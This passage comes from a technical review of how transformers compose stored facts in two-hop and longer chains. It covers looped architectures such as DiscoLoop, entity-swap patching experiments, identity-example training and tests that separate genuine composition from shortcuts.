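At $a = 0.1$, the world-B similarity rises from 0.27 to 0.36, slightly above the original world-A similarity, but accuracy is only 25.9%, compared with 71.1% in world A. If the lengths are roughly equal, training on this kind of state must matter too, not just similarity to the embedding. At $a = 0.5$, the similarity would be 0.80.

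### Removing noise or matching the format

Fu and colleagues describe the state as both noisy and misaligned, and mixing in the embedding addresses both problems. Under the same equal-length assumption, setting $a = 0.5$ raises the state's component along Bob's embedding from 0.27 to 0.63 and halves its other components. So the gain might come from removing noise.

The problem depends on what the "everything else" is. If it is left over from the particular fact that led to Bob, such as traces of Alice, the problem is a lack of context invariance. If it is part of a consistent internal code for Bob that differs from his embedding, the problem is cross-layer alignment.

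The best evidence on this comes from *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* by Zhang and Chen (2026), a separate team from Zhang and colleagues. They used the same two-world design, with short sentences of the form "a's r1's r2 is c". Their looped models, called Baton, have an extra slot at each position. Between passes, the model decodes its prediction of the bridge entity and writes the predicted entity's embedding into a slot, where the answer position can read it in the second pass. One version, trained only to predict answers, answered 99% of world-B queries.

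Zhang and Chen then trained the same model with the undecoded hidden state in the slot, rescaled to the average length of an embedding. World-B accuracy was 2%, a failure they had predicted before running the test. The first pass still predicted the correct bridge entity for at least 99.9% of these queries, and world-A accuracy was 92%.

Perhaps the second pass learned to start from hidden states only for entities that had served as bridges. Noise is a less likely explanation for this result, because the model could evidently find the bridge entity among any leftovers in world A, and a general ability to ignore them should have carried over to world B. Neither the length of the vector nor a failure of the first hop can explain the result.

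The test doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because decoding a state also removes its leftovers. A researcher could separate them better by replacing Bob's state with the average of his states from all the facts that lead to him. World-B entities have about 10 such facts each, so averaging would shrink independent leftovers to about a third of their size but preserve a consistent code. A large gain would suggest that noise is the problem, and little or no gain would suggest that format is.

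### Why the plain looped model scores so low

Zhang and colleagues' looped model reached 60% to 84% on the OO test, far above the 8.3% here. To explain the gap, Fu and colleagues point to the separation between their worlds. Half of all facts are isolated, compared with 5% in the standard test bed, and no training query requires a usable intermediate state for a world-B entity.

The training set also has only 2 compositions per world-A fact, compared with 7.2 per I fact in the standard test bed. This probably explains some of the difference, because the model did worse on familiar material too, scoring 71.1% in world A compared with 100% on the II test. Zhang and Chen doubled the number of compositions to 4 per fact, but their plain looped model still failed in world B.

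A two-world experiment with 7.2 compositions per fact would show how much each difference contributes. It would use 36,000 of world A's 50,000 possible queries. Until someone runs it, the alignment figures are a hint that separation matters. The bridge entity's similarity to its embedding was 0.68 in Zhang and colleagues' looped model, more than twice the values in Fu and colleagues' model, although the 0.68 comes from training queries and Fu and colleagues' values come from test queries.

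### Building the match into the loop

The intervention requires a researcher to know where the bridge entity is. Fu and colleagues therefore designed DiscoLoop, a looped transformer that makes a similar correction at every position between passes:

$$\tilde h^{(r)} = h^{(r)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(\Phi(h^{(r)})\big), \qquad \Phi(h) = \sum_v p_v(h)\,W[v]$$

The next pass takes $\tilde h^{(r)}$ as its input. The term $p_v(h)$ is the probability that the output layer assigns to token $v$, so $\Phi(h)$ is an average of all token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. If the output layer gives Bob a probability of 0.95, the average is mostly Bob's embedding. RMSNorm rescales the average to a standard length. Using this weighted average instead of only the top token's embedding lets the training signal through.

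The gate $\alpha$ controls how much of the embedding the model adds. The symbolic experiments fixed it at 1. In the English-text experiments, the model learned a separate value between 0 and 1 for each position, based on the decoded content. The original hidden state stays in place, so the next pass gets both it and the added embedding. This resembles writing out "Bob" and reading the word back in, but without producing any text.

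Fu and colleagues compared DiscoLoop with a plain looped transformer and an ordinary transformer of the same depth. Each cell gives the approximate percent accuracy in world A, then world B.

| Task | Ordinary | Plain looped | DiscoLoop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two hops, symbols | Under 20 / 0 | 71 / 8 | Nearly 100 / nearly 100 |
| Two hops, "Finley's teacher's wife is" | 40 / 0 | 90 / low | 100 / 95 |
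| Two hops, "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?" | 20 / 0 | 90 / low | 100 / 95 |
| Two hops, after training on two and three hops | Low / low | 40 / 5 | Nearly 100 / 90 |
| Three hops, after the same training | Low / 0 | Low / 0 | Nearly 100 / 65 |

The question format in the third row removes the overlap between facts and queries in the standard test bed. The model learns "Finley's teacher is Anya", but the question puts both relations before Finley's name. DiscoLoop still reached about 95% in world B, so its success doesn't depend on that overlap.

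The three-hop models used three passes and trained on 5,000 two-hop and 5,000 three-hop queries. Fu and colleagues argue that misalignment builds up from hop to hop in the plain looped model. The model's near-zero score adds little support for this, because a 5% success rate for one handover would give about 0.25% for two in a row even without any build-up. By the same calculation, DiscoLoop's 90% for one handover would give 81% for two. It scored 65%, which suggests that longer chains bring some further difficulty even with the correction.

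### When the first pass stops giving the answer

Reading the prediction after the first pass shows whether a looped model has memorised its training queries. Early in training, both looped models answered nearly all of these queries in one pass, but their accuracy on new queries was close to zero. Around epoch 500, DiscoLoop's first-pass accuracy dropped sharply towards zero and its test accuracy in both worlds jumped above 80%. In the experiments with English text, the drop in first-pass accuracy took about 400 epochs for DiscoLoop and more than 2,000 for the plain looped model.

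The collapse is a good sign that the model no longer relies on answers it can retrieve in one pass. It doesn't guarantee generalisation, though. The plain looped model failed in world B even though its first-pass accuracy also ended low, at 8.8%. Fu and colleagues suggest that losing the one-pass answers forces the model to compose in the second pass. But composition could also develop first, with weight decay then eroding one-pass answers that the model no longer uses, and the curves alone don't show which happened first.

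Zhang and Chen did not see the collapse when they tested DiscoLoop. Fu and colleagues don't report the model size or training settings for their synthetic task, so Zhang and Chen had to choose their own. Their plain looped model scored 78% in world A and 0% in world B, similar to the original results. But DiscoLoop scored 11% in world A and 0% in world B, and none of 32 runs with various formats and settings succeeded in world B. First-pass accuracy on the training queries stayed near 100%.

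The correction at the answer position was the cause. If the first pass has memorised an answer, DiscoLoop adds that answer's embedding to the state, and the second pass can copy it. When Zhang and Chen swapped in a wrong entity's embedding at the answer position, the model gave that entity as its answer at least 99% of the time. A swap at the bridge position determined the answer at most 1% of the time.

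They then removed the correction at the answer position and kept it everywhere else. Two runs reached 97% and 100% in world B. Now, when they swapped in another entity at the bridge position, such as Dana, the model gave Dana's wife instead of Bob's. The swap worked for 94% of world-B queries in one run and 99% in the other.

This is strong causal evidence for alignment at the bridge position, but it makes DiscoLoop itself look less dependable. Success also varied with the training settings. With a constant learning rate, the two runs peaked at 98% and 96% but ended at 43% and 13%.

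### Training on every word

In all these experiments, the model learned to predict only the answer. Language models learn to predict every token, so decoding one of their states gives the token the model predicts next. After "Alice's son's", that token is a relation such as "wife", not "Bob", so the correction would add the wrong embedding.

One Baton version, which decodes the bridge entity from an ordinary position in the sentence, had this problem. It answered nearly every world-B query after answer-only training but none after training on every token. When Zhang and Chen removed only the training target at that position, accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell to 6% by the end of training.

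Another version computes the bridge entity in a separate stream that has no training target of its own. Its world-B accuracy peaked at 78% on average and ended at 49%. At the end of training, it still decoded the right bridge entity for most queries and answered every world-B fact correctly. Writing the true bridge entity's embedding into the slot raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so the second hop can fail even when it receives exactly the right embedding.

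Zhang and Chen traced part of the cause to the training targets in the two-hop sentences other than the answer. When they replaced each observed next word with ideal probabilities for all the possible next words, accuracy still declined. It stayed at 99% to 100% only when they also removed those targets. They don't know how the targets damage the second hop.

These results make it hard to interpret Fu and colleagues' pretraining experiment. They trained three looped models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web text and mathematics. Each model applied its 24 layers four times. PonderLM, an earlier design, carries information between passes only as embeddings, whereas DiscoLoop also carries the hidden state. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks was 49.3% for the plain looped model, 49.8% for PonderLM and 50.5% for DiscoLoop.

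DiscoLoop had the best score, or tied for it, on six of the seven benchmarks. Its training loss fell below the plain model's after about 13 billion tokens and stayed lower by up to about 0.01. The gain is small and could partly reflect chance, because the comparison used only one model of each kind. None of the benchmarks isolates two-hop recall. Feeding next-word predictions back into the model may well help with language in general without making the bridge entity easier to look up.

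### Teaching an ordinary transformer that Bob is Bob

Training data can encourage an ordinary transformer, which has no loop to correct, to represent an entity similarly as an answer and as an input. In *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu added a zero-hop task in which the model is given Bob and must answer "Bob". Their main training sets contain only these examples and single facts, so every two-hop test query is an OO query. With the added task, GPT-2-style models that otherwise failed completely could answer some of these queries, and they did well on the simplest dataset.

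Their theory uses a simplified model that adds up one row of scores for each input token. Let $M$ be the matrix of these rows, with one column for each possible answer. Training tends to favour solutions that fit the data with small weights, which Lin and colleagues represent as the problem

$$\min_M \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert M \rVert_*^2 \quad \text{so that every correct answer leads every wrong one by at least 1}$$

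The nuclear norm $\lVert M \rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It tends to be smaller when rows share patterns. With identity examples, the argument goes like this:

1. The fact (Alice, son, Bob) requires Alice's row to favour Bob.
2. The identity example requires Bob's row to favour Bob, and the fact (Bob, wife, Carol) requires the same row to favour Carol.
3. The cheapest solution reuses Bob's pattern in Alice's row, which therefore favours Carol as well.
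4. In the query (Alice, son, wife), the row for "wife" raises the scores of all possible second-hop answers, and Alice's row picks out Carol.

Without the identity examples, Alice's row has to favour only Bob, and Bob's row only Carol, so the two rows share no pattern. Lin and colleagues prove that the optimal solution answers every held-out query correctly with the identity examples and none without them. The positive result relies on assumptions about the form of the optimum, and the evidence that training comes close to it is only experimental.

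In this solution, Alice's row leads directly to Carol. The model doesn't look anything up from an intermediate state for Bob, so this is closer to storing the answer in Alice's embedding than to reusing a representation. The solution works because each subject in the simplest dataset has only one possible two-hop answer.

In *Feature Resemblance*, a GPT-2 model answered 99.7% of test queries correctly with identity examples and none without them. The similarity between the representations of the first and middle entities was 0.96 with identity examples and 0.02 without them. This test has the same limitation, because its query omits the first relation. It is equivalent to asking for Alice's wife and expecting the name of her son's wife, which would be the wrong answer if Alice had a wife herself.

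Lin and colleagues' harder datasets are more informative. They gave each subject $C$ first-hop relations that lead to $C$ different answers. A model that knew the possible answers but couldn't use the first relation would be right about one time in $C$. As $C$ grew, accuracy fell for both the standard GPT-2 model and the simplified one. Accuracy fell more slowly for GPT-2 with smaller initial weights and stayed above $1/C$, so that model must have made some use of the first relation.

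Stronger weight decay also helped. Lin and colleagues argue that both changes strengthen the bias toward shared patterns. Their evidence that the states for "Alice, son" and "Bob" move closer together comes mainly from two-dimensional maps of six examples per setting, and such maps can distort distances.

When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on real facts, the identity task brought no significant gain. They suggest that pretraining already supplies something equivalent, for example through text that repeats itself. After fine-tuning, the models gave the correct city a higher probability even when the prompt omitted the author and read, in effect, "[novel] was born in the city of". Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of the shared pattern their theory describes, but a direct association between the novel and the city would also raise that probability.

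### Comparing the experiments by what they changed

The effect of alignment is clearest in models that already share weights. The mixing intervention leaves every parameter unchanged, and Zhang and Chen's slot experiment changes only the form in which the bridge entity reaches the second pass. Both raise accuracy from under 10% to nearly 100%. Sharing weights is a less specific change because it affects both storage and format.

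No experiment here changes alignment alone in an ordinary transformer on the standard test bed. The closest starting point is the model whose upper half Zhang and colleagues trained on the embeddings of all the facts. Its OO accuracy may be low because O facts produced states too far from the embeddings. A researcher could apply the mixing intervention to that model between layers 4 and 5. If OO accuracy then rose to nearly 100%, stored facts and a matching format would be enough without shared weights.

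The table gives OO accuracy in percent. The rows come from different tests, so only the change within each row is informative.

| What changed | Experiment | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared weights | Zhang and colleagues: standard test bed | About 0 | 60 to 84 |
| Shared weights | Fu and colleagues: two worlds | About 0 | 8 |
| Alignment, with shared weights | Fu and colleagues: embedding mixed in at about 0.5 | 8 | Nearly 100 |
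| Alignment, with shared weights | Fu and colleagues: DiscoLoop | 8 | Nearly 100 |
| Alignment, with shared weights | Zhang and Chen: DiscoLoop without the correction at the answer position, compared with a plain loop | 0 | 97 and 100 |
| Alignment, with shared weights | Zhang and Chen: embedding in the slot instead of a hidden state | 2 | 99 |
| Identity examples, separate weights | Lin and colleagues: GPT-2 | About 0 | High on the simplest data, lower as complexity grows |
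| Identity examples, separate weights | *Feature Resemblance*: GPT-2, first relation omitted from the query | 0 | 99.7 |
| Training of upper layers | Zhang and colleagues: hidden states for O facts | About 0 | Substantially higher |
| Training of upper layers | Zhang and colleagues: embeddings, added to standard training | About 0 | 4 |
| Training of both halves separately | Zhang and colleagues: embeddings | About 0 | 15 |

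## Swapping intermediate entities in longer chains

In a two-hop query, the model uses the bridge entity for only one further lookup, so the effect of a swap can show only in the answer. In a longer chain, it can also show in the intermediate entities that follow. Suppose that Alice's son is Bob, Bob's wife is Carol and Carol works at Acme, and the query is (Alice, son, wife, employer). If the model finds each entity from its state for the previous one, replacing Bob's state with that of another man, Evan, should lead it to Evan's wife and then to her employer. If Bob is also Dana's brother, replacing his state with the one produced by "Dana's brother" should change nothing.

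Decoding an intermediate result can't establish that the model uses it. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) cites an example from Ouro-1.4B, a looped language model, in which a probe could read the first result of a two-step calculation but the model didn't use it.

Massoli and colleagues tested both predictions on ten-hop chains, using the six-pass model that Kohli and colleagues had trained on chains of up to 13 hops. The prompt contains only the starting entity and the relations, so the model has to retrieve all ten facts from its weights.

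### Finding the entity to replace

Massoli and colleagues first located the intermediate entities with linear probes, fitting a separate probe for each pass, layer, hop and token position. The entities became decodable in chain order, each at the position of the relation that leads to it. Earlier entities stayed decodable after later ones appeared in the six-pass model, but became harder to decode in a model trained with varying numbers of passes.

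The model's own output layer revealed much less. The researchers stopped the loop after each pass and used this layer to decode the answer position. In every model they tried, the top token was the starting entity or an intermediate entity other than the last in at most 6.7% of chains. Applying the logit lens only at that position would therefore miss nearly the whole chain.

A swap also has to come at the right time, because replacing an entity that the model has already used for the next lookup may do nothing. At the start of each pass, Massoli and colleagues therefore looked for each query's frontier, the furthest entity that the probes decoded confidently (with a probability above about 0.9) along with every entity before it. They then chose the most common frontier for that pass and kept only the queries that had reached it.

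The replacement state came from a donor chain with a different entity at the frontier but the same relations after it, and the model should give the donor's answer after the swap. Because every relation in this world is a permutation, the donor's answer always differs from the original, so a redirected answer can't be mistaken for an unchanged one. The test would have shown little in Kohli and colleagues' earlier dataset, because the last few relations almost determined the answer and many donors would have shared the original one.

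### Redirecting the rest of the chain

The main intervention replaces only the part of the state that identifies the entity:

$$h'_p = h_p + P_{\text{entity}}\big(h_p^{\text{donor}} - h_p\big)$$

Here $h_p$ is the original state at the frontier's position $p$, and $P_{\text{entity}}$ projects onto the directions that the probe uses to tell entities apart. For 200 entities, these directions span 199 of the state's 768 dimensions. The swap leaves the rest of $h_p$ and the states at all other positions unchanged.

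The table gives the percentage of swaps after which the model's final answer was the donor's. Entities are numbered by how many hops they are from the start. The random control replaces a random 199-dimensional component, rescaled so that the state changes by the same amount as in the main intervention.

| Swap at start of pass | Entity replaced | Queries at this frontier | Entity component | Whole state | Random component |
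| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 51 |
| 2 | 1 | 97 | 97 | 98 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 19 |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 51 | 79 | 84 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 67 | 88 | 92 | 21 |

At passes 2 to 5, swapping the entity produced the donor's answer in 79% to 97% of cases, 67.5 to 81.6 percentage points above the random control. This is strong evidence that later lookups depend on the swapped entity. The state at the frontier can't depend on relations that come later in the prompt, so it can't already contain the answer to this query, and the model has to work out the donor's answer after the swap. Consistent with this, after swaps at passes 1 to 4, the model almost never predicted the donor's answer before the end of pass 5, when the rate reached 77% to 98%.

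No intermediate entity exists yet in pass 1, so the swap replaces the starting entity's embedding. This is the same as asking the donor's question, so the 99% is just the model's ordinary accuracy.

The same fact probably explains the 51% for the random control. A random 199-dimensional component contains on average 199/768, or 26%, of the squared difference $\Delta$ between the donor and original states. Its cosine similarity with the full difference is therefore about

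$$\sqrt{199/768} \approx 0.51$$

At pass 1, the entity component is the entire difference, so the rescaled random change is as long as $\Delta$ and moves the state 51% of the way towards the donor. About half the answers should therefore go to each of the two starting entities. In later passes, the random change still carries some information about the donor, so the margins over this control probably understate how much the entity component matters.

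Replacing only part of a state mixes two runs, so the result may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose using whole-state replacement as the reference for judging these patches. They found that when a learned part of a state has a larger effect than the whole, the excess comes largely from the training objective that selected the part. Massoli and colleagues' entity swap passes this check, since its effect is never larger than the whole-state swap's and is at most 5.2 points smaller. The whole-state swap also inserts a vector from a real run, so the causal conclusion doesn't depend on the projection.

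The rates are lowest at pass 4, where even the whole-state swap reaches only 84%. By then the model may have partly looked up the next entity from the original entity, but too weakly for the probes to count it. Only 51% of queries had the chosen frontier at that pass, so the chains were progressing at different speeds.

### The same entity by another route

To test the second prediction, Massoli and colleagues built donor queries that reach the same frontier entity from a different start through different relations. They left the relations after the frontier unchanged. At passes 2 to 5, the model kept its original answer in 99.57% to 99.87% of cases when they replaced the entity component, and in 98.33% to 99.52% when they replaced the whole state.

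Swapping the whole state is the better test of context invariance, because it also transfers any traces of the route outside the entity component. Those traces changed the answer in fewer than 2% of cases. The different-entity swaps at the same positions show that the model did not ignore the replaced state. Zhang and colleagues used random noise for this check in the two-hop version of the experiment.

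All these swaps used one trained model. The three evaluation seeds changed the test chains and donors but not the weights, so another training run might behave differently. The choice of chains also depended on linear probes, which can miss an entity that the model encodes in some other way. The model's vocabulary has only 217 tokens, with one token for each entity, whereas a name in ordinary text often takes several tokens and has several variants.

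The swaps show that an intermediate entity drives the next lookup. They don't test whether that lookup works for isolated facts, because this world has none. Massoli and colleagues also didn't run the swaps in an ordinary transformer, so the results don't show that weight sharing is responsible. An ordinary model with duplicated storage might well pass both tests.

### How one entity gives way to the next

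Massoli and colleagues also followed the handover from entity 4 to entity 5 in 1,069 chains where entity 4 had just become decodable at the end of pass 2. They grouped the hidden states by entity and measured how much of the variation the groups explain:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g \lVert \bar h_g - \bar h \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h_g$ is the average state for entity $g$, $n_g$ is the number of chains with that entity, and $\bar h$ is the overall average. The researchers subtracted the value for randomly shuffled groups, so a score near 0 means no structure beyond chance.

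The score for entity 4 rose from 0.05 to 0.63 during pass 3, then fell to 0.42 by the end of pass 5. Over passes 3 to 5, the score for entity 5 rose from 0.003 to 0.40. The representation of the next entity therefore forms while the current one is still present.

The two entities may be held in separate vectors, because the researchers joined the states at two positions, those of the fourth and fifth relations. Most chains that share entity 5 reach it from different entities, so its score could hardly rise so far unless those chains had similar states, as context invariance predicts. The cohort covers only one handover in selected chains, and only the swaps show that the current entity drives the next lookup.

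### When the facts are in the prompt

*Inside the Loop* reports a related experiment in which the model needs no stored facts. Each prompt lists the links of a random 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. In a looped model that runs a four-layer block eight times, the intermediate nodes again became decodable in order.

The researchers copied the states at the position before the answer and at the answer's first digit from a donor prompt, which had the same cycle but a different starting node. In two of three runs, the model always gave the donor prompt's answer on six-hop queries when the swap came after the second pass or later. In the third run, the swap had to come after the sixth pass or later.

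They also tried donors with a different cycle. If the copied states held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the links in its own prompt. The model produced the expected node more often than chance in only one of five runs, and in at most 19% of cases in that run, compared with 6% by chance. Because these positions come after the whole prompt, the states may have contained part of the donor's remaining route, or a pointer to a place in the donor's list of links. In Massoli and colleagues' swaps, the replaced position comes before the remaining relations, and all chains draw on the same stored facts, so their result is better evidence that an entity's representation can be reused.

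Putting the facts in the prompt also removes the storage problem of ordinary transformers, because every layer can attend to every link. Even so, when both models used the same learning rate, the looped model solved the task in all five runs, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer with eight times as many parameters failed in all five. At a lower learning rate, the ordinary model succeeded in four of five. Looping can therefore make multi-hop tasks easier to learn for reasons unrelated to where facts are stored, and those reasons may also explain some of its advantage on stored facts.

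One looped model answered 99% of eight-hop queries correctly, although a linear probe could never decode the nodes at hops 2 to 7. The model may have encoded those nodes in a form the probe can't read, or used a method that skips them. In looped models that solve this task, the intermediate nodes commonly become decodable in order, but a model can answer correctly without this.

### Several hops in one pass

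Massoli and colleagues' results don't fit the simplest account of reuse, in which the model completes one lookup on each pass. After a swap at passes 2 to 4, they ran one more pass and applied the probes again. The next two entities now followed the donor's chain in 81% to 98% of cases and the third in 31% to 71%, while the fourth barely changed. One pass through the four layers therefore carries the effect of a swap two or three hops forward. The frontier advances at a similar rate, from entity 1 to 3, then to 5 or 6, then to 8.

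The training conditions seem to set this rate. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) studied looped models that combine a sequence of elements in order, and found that the number of positions they resolve per pass is close to the training length divided by the number of training passes. For a model trained on up to 13 hops with six passes, that gives 2.2 hops per pass. *Inside the Loop* found a similar pattern on eight-hop queries. Models with 16 passes advanced about one hop per pass in two of three runs, while models with four passes, each through an eight-layer block, covered several hops in a single pass.

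The number of hops per pass can also depend on the state that enters the block. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a trained adjustment to that state made the same frozen layers advance either one hop or two. So a hidden state can affect what the next pass does as well as which entity it starts from. Massoli and colleagues' whole-state swaps wouldn't reveal this effect, because each donor state came from the same pass and the same point in the chain as the state it replaced.

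The length of the chains the model learned already implied that it must either store facts in more than one layer of the block or combine some relations before applying them to an entity. When an entity is swapped, the next two entities both change to match, which is consistent with successive lookups in different layers. But the model could also get directly from Bob to Acme and find Carol separately in parallel.

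The swaps also leave it uncertain whether entity representations are aligned across layers. Moving a state for Bob from an early pass to a later one would directly test whether the block can use the same form on both passes. Massoli and colleagues came close to this test when they inserted an entity representation built from other chains and aligned across passes. It redirected the answer about as often as a donor state from the same pass, and slightly more often at pass 4. This suggests that representations of an entity at different depths are closely related, though not necessarily interchangeable without alignment.

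## Telling composition apart from shortcuts

A model can complete "The capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" with "Paris" without using France, because text about the Eiffel Tower often mentions Paris. A model can also guess the right answer from the relation alone. The United States has hosted more Summer Olympics than any other country, so it is a good guess for the host country in anybody's birth year. Both shortcuts lead to the correct answer in Yang, Kassner and colleagues' question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

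The standard test bed uses random facts, so a model can rarely guess an answer from which things tend to appear together. Pretrained models learn from ordinary text, where related things do appear together, so a correct answer from one of them is only weak evidence that it composed two facts.

### Questions that shortcuts can't answer

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built the SOCRATES test set to measure composition without this help. It excludes queries whose head entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. The head can still appear with the bridge entity, and the bridge entity with the answer, because the model has to learn both facts somewhere. They also selected the relations and facts carefully, and removed queries where a model might guess the answer or exploit a partial match.

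Yang, Kassner and colleagues measured latent composability, which is the share of two-hop queries that a model answers correctly without writing out steps, among those where it gets both individual facts right. They found that the best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. The models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning.

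Countries may be easier than years because they appear more often in text as the starting point for other facts, such as their capitals, languages and leaders. This is only a guess, but it would fit the finding that small transformers must be trained on a fact in the second hop before they can use it there.

A filter like this can't be complete. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* notes that filtering documents is hard at the scale of a pretraining corpus, and concludes that the role of memorised answers remains uncertain. Some associations also don't require the two names to appear together. For example, a Spanish-sounding name could suggest that a person's native language is Spanish even if no document mentions both. Still, filtering makes a large difference. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that performance drops by nearly a factor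 of three without direct shortcuts.

The SOCRATES scores come from 2024 models and don't show what current models can do. Newer scores exist for some small models, but under easier conditions. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B correctly answered nearly all the single-hop questions from 20 chains. They also answered 12 and 11 of the composed questions, respectively, about as many as Qwen3-1.7B. One chain links the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, so some of these correct answers may well come from shortcuts.

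### Facts that no training text contains

Researchers who use invented facts don't need to search a corpus for shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found that its models couldn't compose two invented facts learned separately. It also tested whether a model could compose an invented fact with one it already knew.

The researchers made 17 small datasets, each linking about 20 fictional people to real things. One fictional person's favourite programming language, for example, is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone and then asked it 63 kinds of two-hop question, such as when that person's favourite language was released. The model correctly answered over 99% of questions about the invented facts, about 65% of questions about the real facts and roughly 20% of the two-hop questions. If it knew the second fact in every two-hop question it got right, it composed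 about 30% of the pairs in which it knew both facts.

The researchers argue that no shortcut could produce this result. Their argument is convincing for programming languages, because nothing in an invented name points to Scala. It is less certain for a dataset about countries of birth, where the example is Nadia Hassan-Virtanen from Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might associate it directly with Finnish things. This could explain at most part of the 20%, since the questions cover many other subjects.

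The model also did better than chance when both facts were invented but always appeared in the same training document. The paper counts this as successful composition, but its own explanation suggests a shortcut. If "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" always appear together, the model can learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ", without using Hay. This objection doesn't apply when the facts are in the prompt, mixed with those of 10 other chains. The model succeeded there too, but it could attend to both facts and didn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

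### What the subject's hidden state contains

Filtering out questions that allow shortcuts shows how often models succeed without them, but not what happens inside models when they use one. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept both kinds of question and compared the hidden states.

The questions were sorted separately for each of eight models. A question counted as a shortcut if the model could still give the answer after the prompt was reworded and the subject or one of the relations was masked. A question counted as latent reasoning if it wasn't a shortcut, it had a single answer that didn't depend on context, and the model named the right bridge entity when it wrote out its steps. For example, "The primary language spoken in the country where Machu Picchu is located is" counted as latent reasoning, and the Eiffel Tower question counted as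 a shortcut.

Depending on the model, there were 3.7 to 6.7 shortcuts for every case of latent reasoning, and about half of all questions fell into neither group. The masking test could mistake reasoning for a shortcut, because a model given "capital city" and "Eiffel Tower" without the words in between might still retrieve France first. Naming Peru in written reasoning also doesn't prove that the model uses Peru when it answers directly, as the researchers acknowledge.

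They then looked at the last token of the subject, such as "Picchu". In both groups, the final position depended heavily on this token. When they blocked attention between the two over several layers, the probability of the answer fell by at most 40% to 50%. At least part of the relations comes before the subject in these prompts, so the state at "Picchu" can already reflect the question, unlike the state at "Alice" in the standard test bed.

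To see what this state contains, they applied the logit lens and took the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens. The attribute rate is the percentage of these tokens that also appear in Wikipedia passages about a given entity. The table gives this rate for the bridge entity and the answer in two Llama 2 models.

| Questions | Bridge, 7B | Answer, 7B | Bridge, 13B | Answer, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
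| Shortcuts | 5 | 35 | 8 | 38 |
| Latent reasoning | 58 | 38 | 61 | 40 |
| Latent reasoning, after fine-tuning that adds co-occurrence | 27 | 37 | 24 | 36 |

Words related to the answer are about equally common in both groups, but words related to the bridge entity are common only in latent reasoning. The 5% figure seems oddly low for a question like the one about the Eiffel Tower, since passages about France and Paris must share many words.

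The last row comes from the most informative experiment. Yang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text that made subjects and answers appear together more often. On questions that had involved latent reasoning, the bridge entity's attribute rate then fell by more than half, while the answer's hardly changed, as expected if a model stops using Peru as an intermediate step once it has learned to connect Machu Picchu with Spanish. Replacing the subject with another also lowered the original bridge entity's rate, but that would happen however the model reached its answer.

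Another intervention tested whether the model uses the bridge information. The researchers decoded the state at the subject position into scores for every token, lowered the scores of tokens related only to the bridge entity and slightly raised those of tokens related to the subject. They then converted the modified scores $z'$ back into a hidden state:

$$h' = z'\,W_U^{\dagger}$$

Here $W_U^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix that turns hidden states into scores. When they made this change over several consecutive layers, the probability of the correct answer dropped considerably, though less in the larger model. They take this as proof that the bridge information is decisive. It is weaker evidence than swapping in another entity would give, because any damage to the hidden state could have a similar effect. They also report the effect only for latent reasoning. The case would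 be much stronger if the same change had left the shortcut answers intact.

### Sorting questions by their hidden states

Yang, Sun and colleagues used this contrast to classify questions. They labeled a question as latent reasoning if the bridge entity's attribute rate was higher than the answer's. These labels matched the original sorting for 86% to 92% of questions in each group.

The figures are less impressive for finding cases of composition, because shortcuts are much more common. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier would pick out about 288 of the 328 cases of latent reasoning, but also about 182 of the 1,878 shortcuts. Nearly four in ten of the questions it labels as latent reasoning would be shortcuts.

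The researchers also applied the classifier to questions where the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. For example, they stated that William W. Blair was born in Beijing, then asked which county his birthplace is in. A model that goes through the birthplace should change its answer, while one that connects Blair directly with the county should not. The classifier labelled as shortcuts 77% of the questions where Llama 2 7B kept its correct answer and 54% of those where it gave the misleading answer. The difference is in the expected direction, but the classifier still labelled more than half of the questions where the model followed the false statement as shortcuts.

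### Arithmetic that skips the intermediate results

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, avoided stored facts. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model to give the last value in chains of additions and subtractions such as a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b. All calculations were modulo 23, so every result was a number from 0 to 22. The training problems had one to five steps. The test problems didn't repeat calculations from training that would have let the model recall an intermediate result.

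When the steps always came in the order of calculation, the model correctly answered every test problem with up to five steps, 99% of those with six, and nearly 90% of those with seven.

Activation patching suggests that the model worked through the steps one at a time. Lin, Xie and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps, either changing the second result or keeping it the same, and then copied states from the altered problem into the original. The effect of the patches faded after the second step when the second result was the same in both problems, but continued when it differed. The two cases are similar to swapping a bridge entity for the same entity or a different one. The model also lost its ability to solve the problems when each token could attend only to the current step, and quickly regained it once tokens could also attend to the result of the previous step.

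Accuracy was much lower when the training problems presented the steps in random order. On problems in the original order, it was 87% for three steps, 57% for four and 43% for five. Nearly all the drop came from problems in which a variable is subtracted, as in b=3−a. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of steps that subtract a variable.

| Steps in problem | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
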